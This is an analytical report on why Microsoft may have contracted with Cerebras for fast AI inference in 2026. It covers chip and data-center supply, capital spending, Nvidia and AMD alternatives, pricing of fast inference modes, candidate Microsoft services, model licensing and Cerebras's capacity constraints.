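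But a shortage of Maia chips would be a poor reason to choose Cerebras, because the obvious substitute is more GPUs, which already run the same models in the same buildings under the same software. Microsoft would turn to Cerebras for ordinary inference only if it couldn't get enough GPUs or the power to run them, and that shortage would extend well beyond Maia.

Maia is unsuited to very fast decode because its designers chose HBM over SRAM. This is no more a failure than the same choice by Nvidia and Amazon, which have both added SRAM chips for fast decode alongside their HBM accelerators. Amazon is also installing Cerebras systems. Companies with strong HBM chips apparently still see a need for a separate fast machine. Microsoft has announced no SRAM decode chip, and Cerebras would fill that gap.

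The evidence favors the first explanation, although Microsoft has not confirmed it. The timing also suggests that Maia did not catch Microsoft by surprise, because the company signed with Cerebras in the month it announced Maia 300 and must have known the new chip's specifications and schedule. A temporary shortage could still have influenced the contract's size or start date. A contract of about a year, lasting until Maia 300 is widely available, would suggest a stopgap, while one of several years would suggest that Microsoft expects to need faster decode than Maia can supply economically.

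## Microsoft's supply of Nvidia and AMD chips

Microsoft depends for now on chips from Nvidia and, increasingly, AMD, though its own Maia chips may eventually run most of its AI services. It installs the Nvidia and AMD chips in data centers it owns or leases. It also rents computing capacity from specialist cloud companies, which own and run the GPUs.

### Nvidia systems, owned and rented

Microsoft doesn't publish how many Nvidia GPUs it has. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 it bought 485,000 Hopper GPUs, which are two generations older than Rubin. Power capacity is a better guide to recent growth. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had added a gigawatt between April and June, and 88 data centers over the fiscal year. Its total is about 12 gigawatts, according to *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍* (鲍), a Chinese report on its leases. These figures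 also cover ordinary cloud servers, so only part of the capacity runs AI.

Bloomberg reported in September that Microsoft plans to have 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032*). To reach that total, Microsoft would have to add 26 gigawatts in a little over six years, or about one per quarter, which is roughly the pace of last spring.

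Nvidia's next system for Azure is the Vera Rubin rack, which has 72 Rubin GPUs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts in July that Azure would be among the first clouds to install it.

The rented capacity is mostly Nvidia's too. Three of the larger contracts date from autumn 2025, when the suppliers announced these terms:

| Supplier | Announced | What Microsoft contracted for |
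|---|---|---|
| Nebius | September 2025 | $17.4 billion of GPU capacity through 2031 |
| Nscale | October 2025 | About 200,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs in the United States and Europe |
| IREN | November 2025 | $9.7 billion over five years, for GB300s at a 200-megawatt site in Texas |

The IREN contract works out to $9.7 million per megawatt per year. OpenAI's price for Cerebras capacity, about $27 million per megawatt in total, would be lower per year if spread over three years or more. The two contracts may count megawatts differently, and a megawatt of GPUs produces far more text in bulk work than a megawatt of Cerebras systems. Still, a Cerebras megawatt would not necessarily cost Microsoft more to rent than an Nvidia one.

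Some of the rented capacity is late. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) notes that IREN has moved a target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI cloud revenue into 2027. It also cites Bloomberg and CNBC reports that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist clouds. The review could lead Microsoft to rent less or switch suppliers, so it doesn't show whether the company wants more deals of the kind it may have made with Cerebras.

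### AMD's Helios racks

Microsoft and AMD announced in July 2026 that Azure would install Helios, AMD's first rack-sized AI system, on a large scale to run inference for frontier models. *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) describes a double-width rack with 72 of AMD's MI455X GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM, or about 430 gigabytes per GPU. That is about 50% more than Rubin has. The extra memory leaves room for larger models and more users' KV caches, which helps with big batches, but each user still gets output far more slowly than on an SRAM machine.

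Neither company has given a price. Prickett Morgan expects the order to cover "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Those estimates are most consistent if the GPU count is at the low end. Microsoft would pay $25,000 to $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack, if it bought 200,000, but only $10,000 to $20,000 if it bought 500,000, which is very cheap for a top accelerator. Even $5 billion is well above the $2.85 billion that Cerebras expects to earn from all its customers in 2027.

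### Capital spending in the October results

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital expenditure between July and September 2026, the first quarter of its fiscal year. It had forecast more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed the shortfall partly to delays in capacity due from other companies. 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that some of those deliveries have slipped to the second half of the fiscal year, January to June 2027.

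About three quarters of the money went to short-lived assets, mainly processors and the equipment around them. Most of the rest went to land and buildings.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $41 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Share for short-lived assets | About two thirds | About three quarters |
| Short-lived assets | About $27 billion | About $34 billion |
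| Long-lived assets | About $14 billion | About $11 billion |

The drop in the last row comes from an accounting change, so it doesn't mean that Microsoft is building less. In July the company began to assume that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. A lease that covers most of a building's life is called a finance lease, and accountants treat it as a purchase and count it in capital expenditure. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's new leases now count as ordinary rent and are left out of the figure. Part of the processor spending reflects higher prices for memory and other components.

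By the end of June, Microsoft had committed $329.1 billion to leases that had not yet begun, up from $196.6 billion three months earlier. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) reported in July that this was the largest increase so far. Most of the leases are for data centers, and the total is more than seven times Microsoft's capital expenditure last quarter.

*Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects its spending to keep rising, with more than $50 billion this quarter and about $170 billion in calendar 2026.

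### Shortages of chips, power and buildings

Hood told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Azure's revenue had just grown 48% to $33.17 billion, more than analysts expected despite the late deliveries (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). She didn't say whether Microsoft was short of GPUs or of data center space ready to run them, a distinction that matters for the Cerebras deal.

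In October 2025, Hood said that Microsoft had been short of space or power, not GPUs and CPUs, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Microsoft's later limits on customers fit this explanation. 鲍 reports that Microsoft has restricted new cloud subscriptions in important American and European markets, and that some customers who couldn't get more capacity in the region they needed signed with competitors. Because Microsoft can ship chips to any region but can't move buildings or grid connections, a regional shortage suggests that space or power is the problem. Microsoft contributed to the shortage by pausing part of its leasing for most of 2025.

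Chips have also become harder to get. Prickett Morgan wrote in July that AMD and Nvidia had already sold every GPU and CPU they could make for the rest of 2026. Feldman, who sells an alternative to GPUs, also describes long lead times for them. But the shortage mainly hurts buyers who didn't order in time, and Microsoft is one of the customers buying that output. In July Hood still described processors as having relatively short lead times, which let Microsoft order them late and cut back quickly if demand fell. She also pointed to spot-market prices as a sign of scarcity. Buildings and power probably still limit Microsoft more than chips do, but the evidence for that is weaker than it was in 2025.

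The late third-party deliveries don't settle the question, because a specialist cloud can miss a date over a problem with a transformer, a cooling system or a GPU shipment. The customer loses the same finished capacity in each case.

What Cerebras can do about either shortage depends on where its machines go:

| What Microsoft is short of | Cerebras hosts the machines | Microsoft installs them in Azure data centers |
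|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Adds processors from another supplier | Adds processors from another supplier |
| Power and finished buildings | Adds both, if Cerebras has space | Uses up Azure's own |

Cerebras wafers use no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so they don't compete with GPUs for those memory stacks, which have become expensive. But Cerebras is also short of data center space, which limits how much computing capacity its hosting can add.

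Revenue from the Cerebras deal should begin between January and March 2027, when the delayed third-party capacity should also start to arrive. This timing weakens the case that Microsoft needed Cerebras to fill an urgent gap. If both arrive on schedule, the Cerebras machines will add to the third-party capacity instead of covering for its delay. They would be more useful if the other suppliers were late again.

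Microsoft is also getting more work out of the machines it has. Nadella said in July that Copilot throughput had risen fourfold since the start of the year, and that Microsoft had cut the time from a GPU's arrival to its first use by nearly half in its largest regions. According to 凤凰网, Hood said in October that similar engineering work had freed up capacity for Foundry. For a 12-gigawatt fleet, a 1% improvement is equivalent to adding 120 megawatts, which is more than half of what Cerebras may have left for customers other than OpenAI by the end of 2027.

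Demand is also growing. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results list $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue not yet earned. Herrera reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, or almost $7 billion a year, whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft has to reserve machines for Anthropic that Copilot and smaller Azure customers can't use.

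### How small Cerebras is beside Microsoft's spending

Cerebras's forecast revenue for 2027 is about 6% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in a single quarter. The table converts this and other Cerebras figures into the time Microsoft takes to spend or build the same amount.

| Cerebras | Time for Microsoft at its recent pace |
|---|---|
| $2.85 billion, forecast revenue from all customers in 2027 | 6 days of capital expenditure |
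| $330 million, the illustrative payment by Microsoft in 2027 | 16 hours of capital expenditure |
| 700 megawatts, all capacity secured for delivery by the end of 2027 | 9 weeks of new capacity |
| 200 megawatts, the part that may be left after OpenAI's share | 18 days of new capacity |

The comparison is inexact because fees for a hosted service include electricity and staff, and Microsoft would normally count them as operating costs instead of capital expenditure. But no accounting adjustment would close a gap this wide.

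The deal is therefore too small to be a general replacement for Microsoft's Nvidia purchases. If half of the $34 billion for short-lived assets went to Nvidia, that would be $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, and a $330 million Cerebras contract would be about half a percent of it. Nvidia could probably sell any GPUs Microsoft didn't buy to someone else. To take even a tenth of Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets, Cerebras would need almost five times the revenue it expects from all its customers in 2027.

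First contracts sometimes grow. The reported value of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, for example, roughly doubled in about three months. Growth on that scale would make Cerebras a significant supplier to Microsoft, but it would take years and many more buildings.

Cerebras systems can also increase the number of GPUs a cloud needs for its fast service, because the newer designs leave prefill to GPUs. At Microsoft, Cerebras could take only a narrow part of Nvidia's business, the machines for very fast decode.

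### Nvidia's Groq machines

Nvidia entered that market in December 2025 by agreeing to license technology from Groq, a startup that built inference chips around SRAM. It also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff. The license is non-exclusive, and Groq remained a separate company. TechRadar put the price at $20 billion, about seven times what Cerebras expects to earn in 2027.

Nvidia introduced the Groq 3 LPX in March 2026. By Nvidia's specifications, an LPX rack reads its SRAM at about 40 petabytes per second. A CS-4 rack has almost the same amount of SRAM but reads it about three times as fast.

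Nvidia also divides the work differently, splitting the two main parts of decode within each layer of a model. Rubin GPUs store the KV cache and run attention, which reads the cache to relate the new token to earlier ones. The LPX multiplies the result by large blocks of weights, such as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Long conversations therefore take up HBM, which is plentiful, instead of SRAM. But data has to cross between the two machines twice in every layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 160 crossings for each token. The Cerebras design moves a request's cache across the network once and then runs decode on the wafers.

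Microsoft has not announced the LPX for Azure, and no Azure service is publicly known to run on it. On the July call, Nadella named only Vera Rubin and Helios as upcoming systems. Even so, Microsoft could be testing the LPX or have ordered it.

Nvidia's LPX would be easier for Azure to adopt, because it works beside the Vera Rubin racks that Microsoft is already installing and comes from a supplier whose software Microsoft's engineers know well. The need for fast decode therefore probably doesn't fully explain why Microsoft chose Cerebras. Hosting might be a reason, since Cerebras can offer a building with power as well as the machine. Cerebras's experience might be another. It had been selling fast inference for years and by August was running one of OpenAI's leading models, while Nvidia's best published LPX result comes from a small model in Nvidia's own data center. It is also possible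 that Microsoft wants both machines.

### Bargaining with Nvidia

Companies that buy this much from one supplier like to have others, which can help them negotiate better terms. If Microsoft spends $68 billion a year with Nvidia, a price cut of half a percent is worth $340 million, enough to pay for the whole illustrative Cerebras contract. Earlier delivery or a larger share of a new chip's first production run would also be worth a lot to Microsoft, because it can't meet demand.

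Nvidia's deal with Groq makes a second source of fast machines particularly useful to Microsoft. A cloud company that wants an SRAM system can now buy one from Nvidia, which also supplies most of its GPUs, and Nvidia could offer both as a package. Microsoft can more easily refuse unattractive terms if it already has Cerebras machines in service.

But a threat to buy elsewhere works only if the buyer can carry it out. Nvidia knows roughly how much capacity Cerebras has, and that OpenAI has a claim to most of it. Nvidia also has other customers waiting, and a supplier that has sold everything it can make has little reason to offer a discount to keep half a percent of a customer's orders. Microsoft already has far stronger alternatives in Maia, with a possible million chips in 2027, and in Helios, with an order that may cover hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so adding Cerebras does little to improve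 its bargaining position on ordinary GPUs.

Software costs make small volumes even less attractive. Each type of chip needs engineers to adapt models to it, test them and fix what breaks. If this took 50 people at $500,000 a year each, the $25 million would add almost 8% to a $330 million contract but only 0.25% to a $10 billion one. Microsoft also wants capacity that it can move between jobs. In July, Hood described Azure's infrastructure as "pretty fungible," meaning it can serve whichever models customers choose. Cerebras machines are less fungible, and if demand fell, a multiyear commitment to rent them would be harder to cut than a future GPU order.

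This work may be modest. Azure's catalog has more than 11,000 models, but a fast service might need only a handful. If Cerebras hosts the machines, its engineers would do most of the adapting, as they have already done for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft would mainly have to connect the service to its billing, security and request routing.

The partnership that Nvidia and Cerebras announced on 1 December further weakens the bargaining argument. A customer who buys their joint system chooses Cerebras over the LPX but still buys Nvidia's GPUs for prefill. Nvidia says the two companies are also exploring the use of NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' processors use Nvidia's fast links between chips, and MGX, Nvidia's open rack design. A Cerebras system that relied on this technology would be a weaker alternative to Nvidia than an independent one.

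Microsoft signed in October, before the partnership was public, so the announcement can't show what Microsoft intended. Microsoft could also still offer a fast service without Nvidia GPUs. AMD has promised a system that uses Helios racks for prefill and Cerebras systems for decode, and Microsoft is already buying Helios. That option might give Microsoft some leverage in negotiating over the LPX, but much less in negotiating over $68 billion of GPUs.

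## Which Microsoft services could use Cerebras systems

Neither Microsoft nor Cerebras had named a service or an AI model for the new systems by early December 2026. Microsoft gave more detail about its order for AMD's Helios racks. David Harris (2026), in *AMD Expands Microsoft Foothold With New Azure AI Deal*, quotes Microsoft and AMD as saying that Helios would power "frontier model AI inference for Microsoft, its AI customers" and support Azure's AI services. Microsoft could have described a Cerebras service at its Ignite conference, five days after Feldman named Microsoft as a customer. Ulag (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, introduces the Azure news there with software for modernizing applications and building AI agents.

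The closest thing to a hint is a Cerebras blog post of 17 November, in which Talpade writes that "agentic applications like Muse, Copilot, and Codex" are growing rapidly and need highly interactive inference. Talpade is describing demand across the industry and doesn't say that any of the three runs on Cerebras systems. The names may come from a list of customers, since Meta, which makes the Muse AI, and OpenAI, which makes the coding tool Codex, have both used Cerebras. Even so, "Copilot" doesn't identify a specific service, because Microsoft has many products with that name.

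### When speed is worth paying for

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code tester between them. Suppose an agent calls its model 50 times in succession, and the model writes 1,000 tokens each time. Those 50,000 tokens take 500 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 50 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. The tools also take time, which a faster model does not reduce.

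| Time spent on tools | Total at 100 tokens per second | Total at 1,000 tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 s | 50 s | 10 times |
| 200 s | 700 s | 250 s | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 s | 1,500 s | 1,050 s | 1.4 times |

The general rule, which engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

gain for the whole task = 1 ÷ (1 − g + g ÷ s)

Here g is the share of the original time spent generating text, and s is how many times faster generation becomes. With 200 seconds of tool use, g is 71%, and even an infinitely fast model would finish the task only 3.5 times as fast.

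A test by Cerebras shows the same effect. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed tasks from GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, 5.6 times as fast on Cerebras as on OpenAI's standard service, although it generates tokens up to 14 times as fast there. If token generation was 14 times as fast throughout, it took about 88% of the task time on the standard service, and other delays took almost two thirds of the task time on Cerebras. A still faster chip would therefore help much less.

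Whether the time saved is worth the money depends on who is waiting. OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of the cost. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November, charges three times the Standard rate for GPT-6.2 models on Ultrafast, the company's fastest service, and six times from March 2027. Suppose the agent in the example also rereads 100,000 tokens of stored history at each call, or 5 million in total. Leaving out any new input, the task would cost:

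| Model | Standard | Ultrafast until the end of February | Ultrafast from March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1 | $3 | $6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4 | $12 | $24 |

If Ultrafast raised the speed from 100 tokens per second to 1,000, it would save 7.5 minutes. That time is worth $12.50 if a programmer who costs $100 an hour would otherwise wait. On Sol, the fast service costs less than that extra $12.50 at either price. On Astra, the more expensive model, it adds $8 until the end of February, which is less than the time is worth, and $20 afterwards, which is more. A programmer who does other work while waiting saves less than $12.50 and may not want the fast service even on Sol.

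Overnight jobs run without a user waiting for the result. OpenAI takes 40% off the Standard rate for eligible background requests that can take up to eight hours. From March, a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra will cost $24 at this discounted rate and $240 at the Ultrafast rate.

### OpenAI's fast modes

OpenAI is the closest precedent for Microsoft because it rents Cerebras capacity for its own products and for businesses that use its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) reports Feldman's account that the technical conversations that led to the contract began while engineers from the two companies were preparing gpt-oss, an open model, for Cerebras machines.

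The first product was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, in February 2026. It was the first OpenAI GPT model that did not run on Nvidia hardware, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* explains that it was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so programmers who chose it gave up some capability for speed.

In August OpenAI removed most of that compromise by putting GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras. The new Ultrafast mode ran at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times as fast as Standard, which implies about 54 tokens per second for Standard. OpenAI already offered a cheaper way to get faster output. Its *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast as Standard, or about 134 tokens per second.

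| Fast service | Began | Hardware | Speed | Price | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 2026 | Cerebras | More than 1,000 tokens per second | No separate price found | ChatGPT Pro subscribers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | August 2026 | Cerebras | Up to 750 tokens per second | None published at launch | Selected business customers |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | By October 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Up to 8 times Standard | 6 times Standard | Developers, and eligible ChatGPT Work and Codex users |
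| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol Ultrafast | November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 3 times Standard, then 6 times from March | Developers |

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) lists tasks that OpenAI expected to benefit: diagnosing a system failure during the outage, checking suspicious transactions, answering customers by voice, and helping shoppers before they abandon a purchase. OpenAI's researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, they could begin to fit several rounds into a working day. OpenAI also published praise from early customers, including the trading firm Jane Street, but it chose which customers and comments to include.

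Demand appears to have been strong. According to ServerNews, Cerebras said on the November call that GPT-5.6 in Ultrafast mode had exceeded all expectations. It also said that it lacked the capacity for a full launch of Ultrafast, including for Astra, although running Astra was technically possible. Customers had to apply, and OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says the company would choose among them by type of work and available capacity. The August launch came with no date for general release, according to *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview* (2026). Because OpenAI could choose its customers freely and the price was unpublished, it is hard to tell how many businesses would pay the full cost.

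OpenAI then launched Ultrafast for Astra on Nvidia chips. Dion Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, attributes the speed gain to OpenAI's improvements to the software that runs its models on Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI used its own AI models to help write that software. According to Zhitong Finance, Feldman had told analysts in August that fast tokens from a frontier model were available only through OpenAI and Cerebras, but the Nvidia launch made that out of date within seven weeks.

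The Nvidia version weakens the case that Microsoft needs Cerebras to run frontier models quickly, because Microsoft has plenty of Blackwell GPUs. It doesn't eliminate the case, because OpenAI hasn't published Astra's speed in tokens per second, and a GPU that serves each user eight times as fast serves far fewer users at once. The introductory discount on GPT-6.2 suggests that OpenAI had spare fast capacity, which would be odd if the service depended on Cerebras machines that were already full. The service probably runs at least partly on GPUs too.

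### GitHub Copilot and coding agents

GitHub Copilot has the clearest need for speed among Microsoft's products. Its agents read files, write changes, run tests and try again, often while a programmer watches. Programmers can also switch to faster tools. Sacra reports that Cognition's coding model SWE-1.5 runs on Cerebras at up to 950 tokens per second, about 13 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's Codex offers Ultrafast to eligible users.

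Code completion, Copilot's oldest feature, would gain little from Cerebras systems. It suggests the next few words of code as the programmer types, and a 20-token suggestion takes 0.2 seconds to generate at 100 tokens per second. A Cerebras system could cut most of that time, but the request would still have to travel to the data center and back, and a small model on an ordinary GPU is already fast enough to be useful.

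GitHub has charged extra for speed before. In February 2026 it began a preview of a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which generated text up to 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version. After an introductory offer, each prompt used 30 of a subscriber's "premium requests" instead of three, a tenfold increase in price. That was much worse value than OpenAI's Ultrafast. A faster option at a similar price would be easier to sell.

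Copilot lets users choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft would need a model that programmers want and that it has the right to run on Cerebras machines. Programmers want OpenAI's models, and Microsoft probably has the right to run them there.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and voice

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Teams, has less need for faster chips. A 300-word email is about 400 tokens, which take 4 seconds to generate at 100 tokens per second and 0.4 seconds at 1,000, but the user then spends a minute or more reading it. Longer jobs, such as building a spreadsheet from 20 reports, are a better fit because they resemble the GDP-Val tasks. However, the assistant also has to search the customer's files, and a faster chip doesn't speed up that search.

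Notion, an office app for notes and shared documents, already uses Cerebras to answer questions about a company's files in under 300 milliseconds, according to Sacra. People notice a delay of even a second or two when they search for a short answer.

The price of Microsoft 365 Copilot is a larger obstacle. Microsoft has mostly sold it by monthly subscription, and the standard business version has a list price of $30 per user. A million output tokens a month from GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $10 at OpenAI's Standard rate and $60 at its full Ultrafast rate. Microsoft's own costs are lower than OpenAI's retail prices, but if they rose by a similar multiple, they would still use up much of the subscription fee. Microsoft would have to reserve the fast service for certain tasks or charge extra for it. Copilot mostly uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the question of hosting rights applies here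 too.

Voice assistants need speed to shorten the pause before they answer. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, so any modern chip can generate words faster than a computer can say them. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the caller waits one second at 1,000 tokens per second and 10 seconds at 100, which is a very long pause in a conversation.

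Microsoft wants businesses to build such assistants on Azure, and *Microsoft Foundry expands model choice with voice agents and continuous optimization* (Schuchman, 2026) announced new voice tools in September. But fast reasoning is expensive compared with ordinary voice service. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for an active session with GPT-Live, its conversational voice model. At the full Ultrafast rate, 1,000 tokens of reasoning from GPT-6.2 Sol cost 6 cents, so one hard question would cost more than a minute of conversation. A business might accept that for a support call that would otherwise go to a person paid $20 an hour, or about 33 cents a minute, but it would make less sense for a free weather assistant.

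Microsoft does not need Cerebras systems to turn text into speech. Its MAI-Voice-1 model, released in August 2025, could generate a minute of audio in less than a second on a single GPU.

### Foundry and Microsoft's own models

Foundry would be the easiest place to start. Businesses already pay for models there by the token, so Microsoft could add a fast version of a model at a higher price and let each customer decide whether to use it. A product team would not have to redesign anything. Foundry customers also build many of the applications on OpenAI's list, such as customer support and fraud checks.

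The schedule makes models that Cerebras already runs more likely choices. Cerebras expects revenue from Microsoft within six months of the October signing, which leaves little time to adapt an unfamiliar model and test it for business use. The candidates are therefore open models such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6, or GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI's terms allow it. This argument is weaker if Microsoft is paying for capacity from the start and will open a service later.

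Fast service on last year's model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, may not attract many buyers. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. Microsoft would want Cerebras to adapt new models soon after their release, as Cerebras did with GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI's current pace of releases, a model that took three months to adapt would be out of date before its fast version appeared.

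Microsoft's MAI models are another possibility. Microsoft owns them, so it could run them on any hardware without permission, and its researchers could design future versions to suit a wafer's small memory. Sacra reports that OpenAI and Cerebras are already designing future models together in this way, and that Amazon planned to offer its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware in 2026. But a fast mode sells best for a model that customers already want, and Microsoft's main AI products have relied mostly on OpenAI. MAI models are also the easiest for Microsoft to fit to its Maia chip, because it controls the design of both. Cerebras systems would need to be clearly faster to justify a second version.

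### Which outside models Microsoft may host

Anyone can run an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b under its license. Microsoft's right to run OpenAI's other models depends on a contract that the two companies have rewritten twice since autumn 2025.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including model weights and inference code. In April 2026 they kept the 2032 date but made the license non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft can therefore still run OpenAI's models in Copilot and sell them through Azure.

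The published license terms don't limit Microsoft to one kind of chip. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models on Maia as well as on GPUs, so it evidently doesn't need Nvidia hardware to comply. The license would probably also allow it to run the models on Cerebras systems installed in Azure data centers.

Hosting by Cerebras is less certain. Microsoft would have to copy the weights, which are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets, to machines that Cerebras owns and operates, and the published summaries don't show whether it may do so. OpenAI has already trusted Cerebras with the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, so security alone is unlikely to rule this out. However, Cerebras received those weights to run OpenAI's service, which doesn't entitle it to run the model for Microsoft. The two services would also compete for customers and machines, so OpenAI might be reluctant to help beyond what its contract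 requires.

The April terms may have given Microsoft a reason to want fast hardware. OpenAI agreed to launch its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities those products need. A product that depends on 750 tokens per second could fall under that exception if Azure had no hardware fast enough to run it. OpenAI offered Ultrafast first through its own API, although neither company has connected that decision to this clause.

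Microsoft has no publicly known comparable license for Anthropic's Claude models. Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025 under an agreement in which Anthropic also committed to buy computing from Azure. At launch, Anthropic ran the models itself, and Microsoft provided access and billing. Anthropic's commitment doesn't by itself give Microsoft control of the models' weights. Microsoft would need Anthropic's permission, and probably help from its engineers, to offer Claude on Cerebras systems.

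Anthropic may be interested in this. In Er's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 in its own fast mode runs at about 150 tokens per second, a fifth of the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast. No public evidence shows that the three companies have discussed it.

### Fast service on other clouds

Microsoft will compete in this market with Amazon and Oracle, which also plan to sell Cerebras inference in 2027. Amazon plans to do so around the time Microsoft's payments to Cerebras should begin, and it also has a fast chip of its own.

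A business that keeps its data on Azure would have reasons to stay there. It has already agreed on security and billing terms with Microsoft, and an agent loses time on every tool call if its tools run on Azure but its model runs on another cloud. However, an extra 0.1 seconds per call would add only 5 seconds to the 50-call example, while faster generation saves 450 seconds. Customers who care enough about speed could therefore split their work between clouds, or buy directly from Cerebras or OpenAI.

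OpenAI can also use other clouds, which adds to the pressure on Microsoft. If OpenAI offered Ultrafast through Amazon, which will soon have Cerebras systems, Azure would lack one of the fastest versions of the models it built its AI business on. No such offer was public by early December, and Cerebras would need more capacity to support one.

Competition will also limit what Microsoft can charge in Foundry. Amazon, Oracle and Cerebras can sell the same open model on the same machines, so a customer can choose the cheapest. Microsoft has more freedom to set prices for GitHub Copilot, because rivals can match its speed but can't sell Copilot. If Microsoft wants a high return from scarce Cerebras capacity, a paid fast mode for Copilot's coding agents is probably the better use, even though a Foundry offering would be easier to launch.

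## Whether Cerebras can deliver the capacity

Cerebras has a harder time finding space to run its fast service than selling it to Microsoft. It was already late delivering capacity to OpenAI when it signed with Microsoft, and it blames the delay on data center buildings rather than its machines.

### From wafer to working service

TSMC makes Cerebras's wafers on a 5-nanometer process, older than the 3-nanometer process it uses for Microsoft's Maia 200. Cerebras needs few wafers compared with the more than 15 million of all kinds that TSMC can process a year. If 560 of Cerebras's 700 megawatts of planned data center capacity are left for the machines after cooling and electrical losses, that is enough power for about 22,000 CS-3s with one wafer each, or 13,000 wafers in CS-4s, which draw more power per wafer. However, TSMC is Cerebras's only wafer supplier.

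Cerebras shares the next steps, assembly and testing, with the contract manufacturers Flex and Sanmina. Wallstreetcn's *Cerebras电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November earnings call, reports that Cerebras expects its manufacturing capacity at the end of 2026 to be more than ten times its January level, with more factories to follow in 2027. A finished machine then needs a building with power and cold water. Before a hosted service can start to earn money, technicians must install the machine and connect it to the network, and engineers must load and test the customer's models.

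Cerebras avoids the shortages of HBM and advanced packaging that hold up GPU makers. Only a few companies make HBM, and Feldman expects the memory shortage and price increases to last into 2028. Advanced packaging is the step in which a factory mounts a processor and its HBM stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. Nvidia, AMD and the designers of most other large AI chips compete for that factory time. A wafer-scale engine needs neither HBM nor this packaging step because its memory is on the wafer.

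This advantage shrinks when Cerebras splits requests with GPUs, because the GPUs that run prefill need HBM and advanced packaging. Cerebras's own packaging also relies on unusual parts that a buyer can't easily get elsewhere, such as the flexible connector between the wafer and the circuit board.

### Why Cerebras blames the buildings

"Buildings are the limiting factor," Feldman said in June, as The Next Web reported. In November, he told analysts that Cerebras had the manufacturing capacity and materials it needed but was waiting for land, power and finished building shells.

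He has an obvious reason to blame a shortage of buildings, which affects the whole industry, rather than a manufacturing problem, which would be Cerebras's own. But the company's forecasts support him. For the fourth quarter, Cerebras expects cloud revenue to stay roughly flat, near $145 million, and hardware revenue to be about twice the third quarter's. A company short of machines could hardly double its hardware sales, so Cerebras seems to have machines to sell but too few places to run them itself.

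Cerebras has also paid heavily for space. In June, it said it would rent back some of its own systems from a customer that already had them installed. Quartz (2026) reports that chief financial officer Komin expected this to lower the cloud business's core gross margin by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026. At third-quarter revenue, that reduction equals about $15 million to $22 million a quarter.

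### 700 megawatts by the end of 2027

In August, Cerebras reported 600 megawatts of data center capacity, some of it already running. By November, the total had grown to about 700 megawatts. All of it is due by the end of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn and 钛媒体's *AI芯片公司Cerebras美股盘前大涨近20%*.

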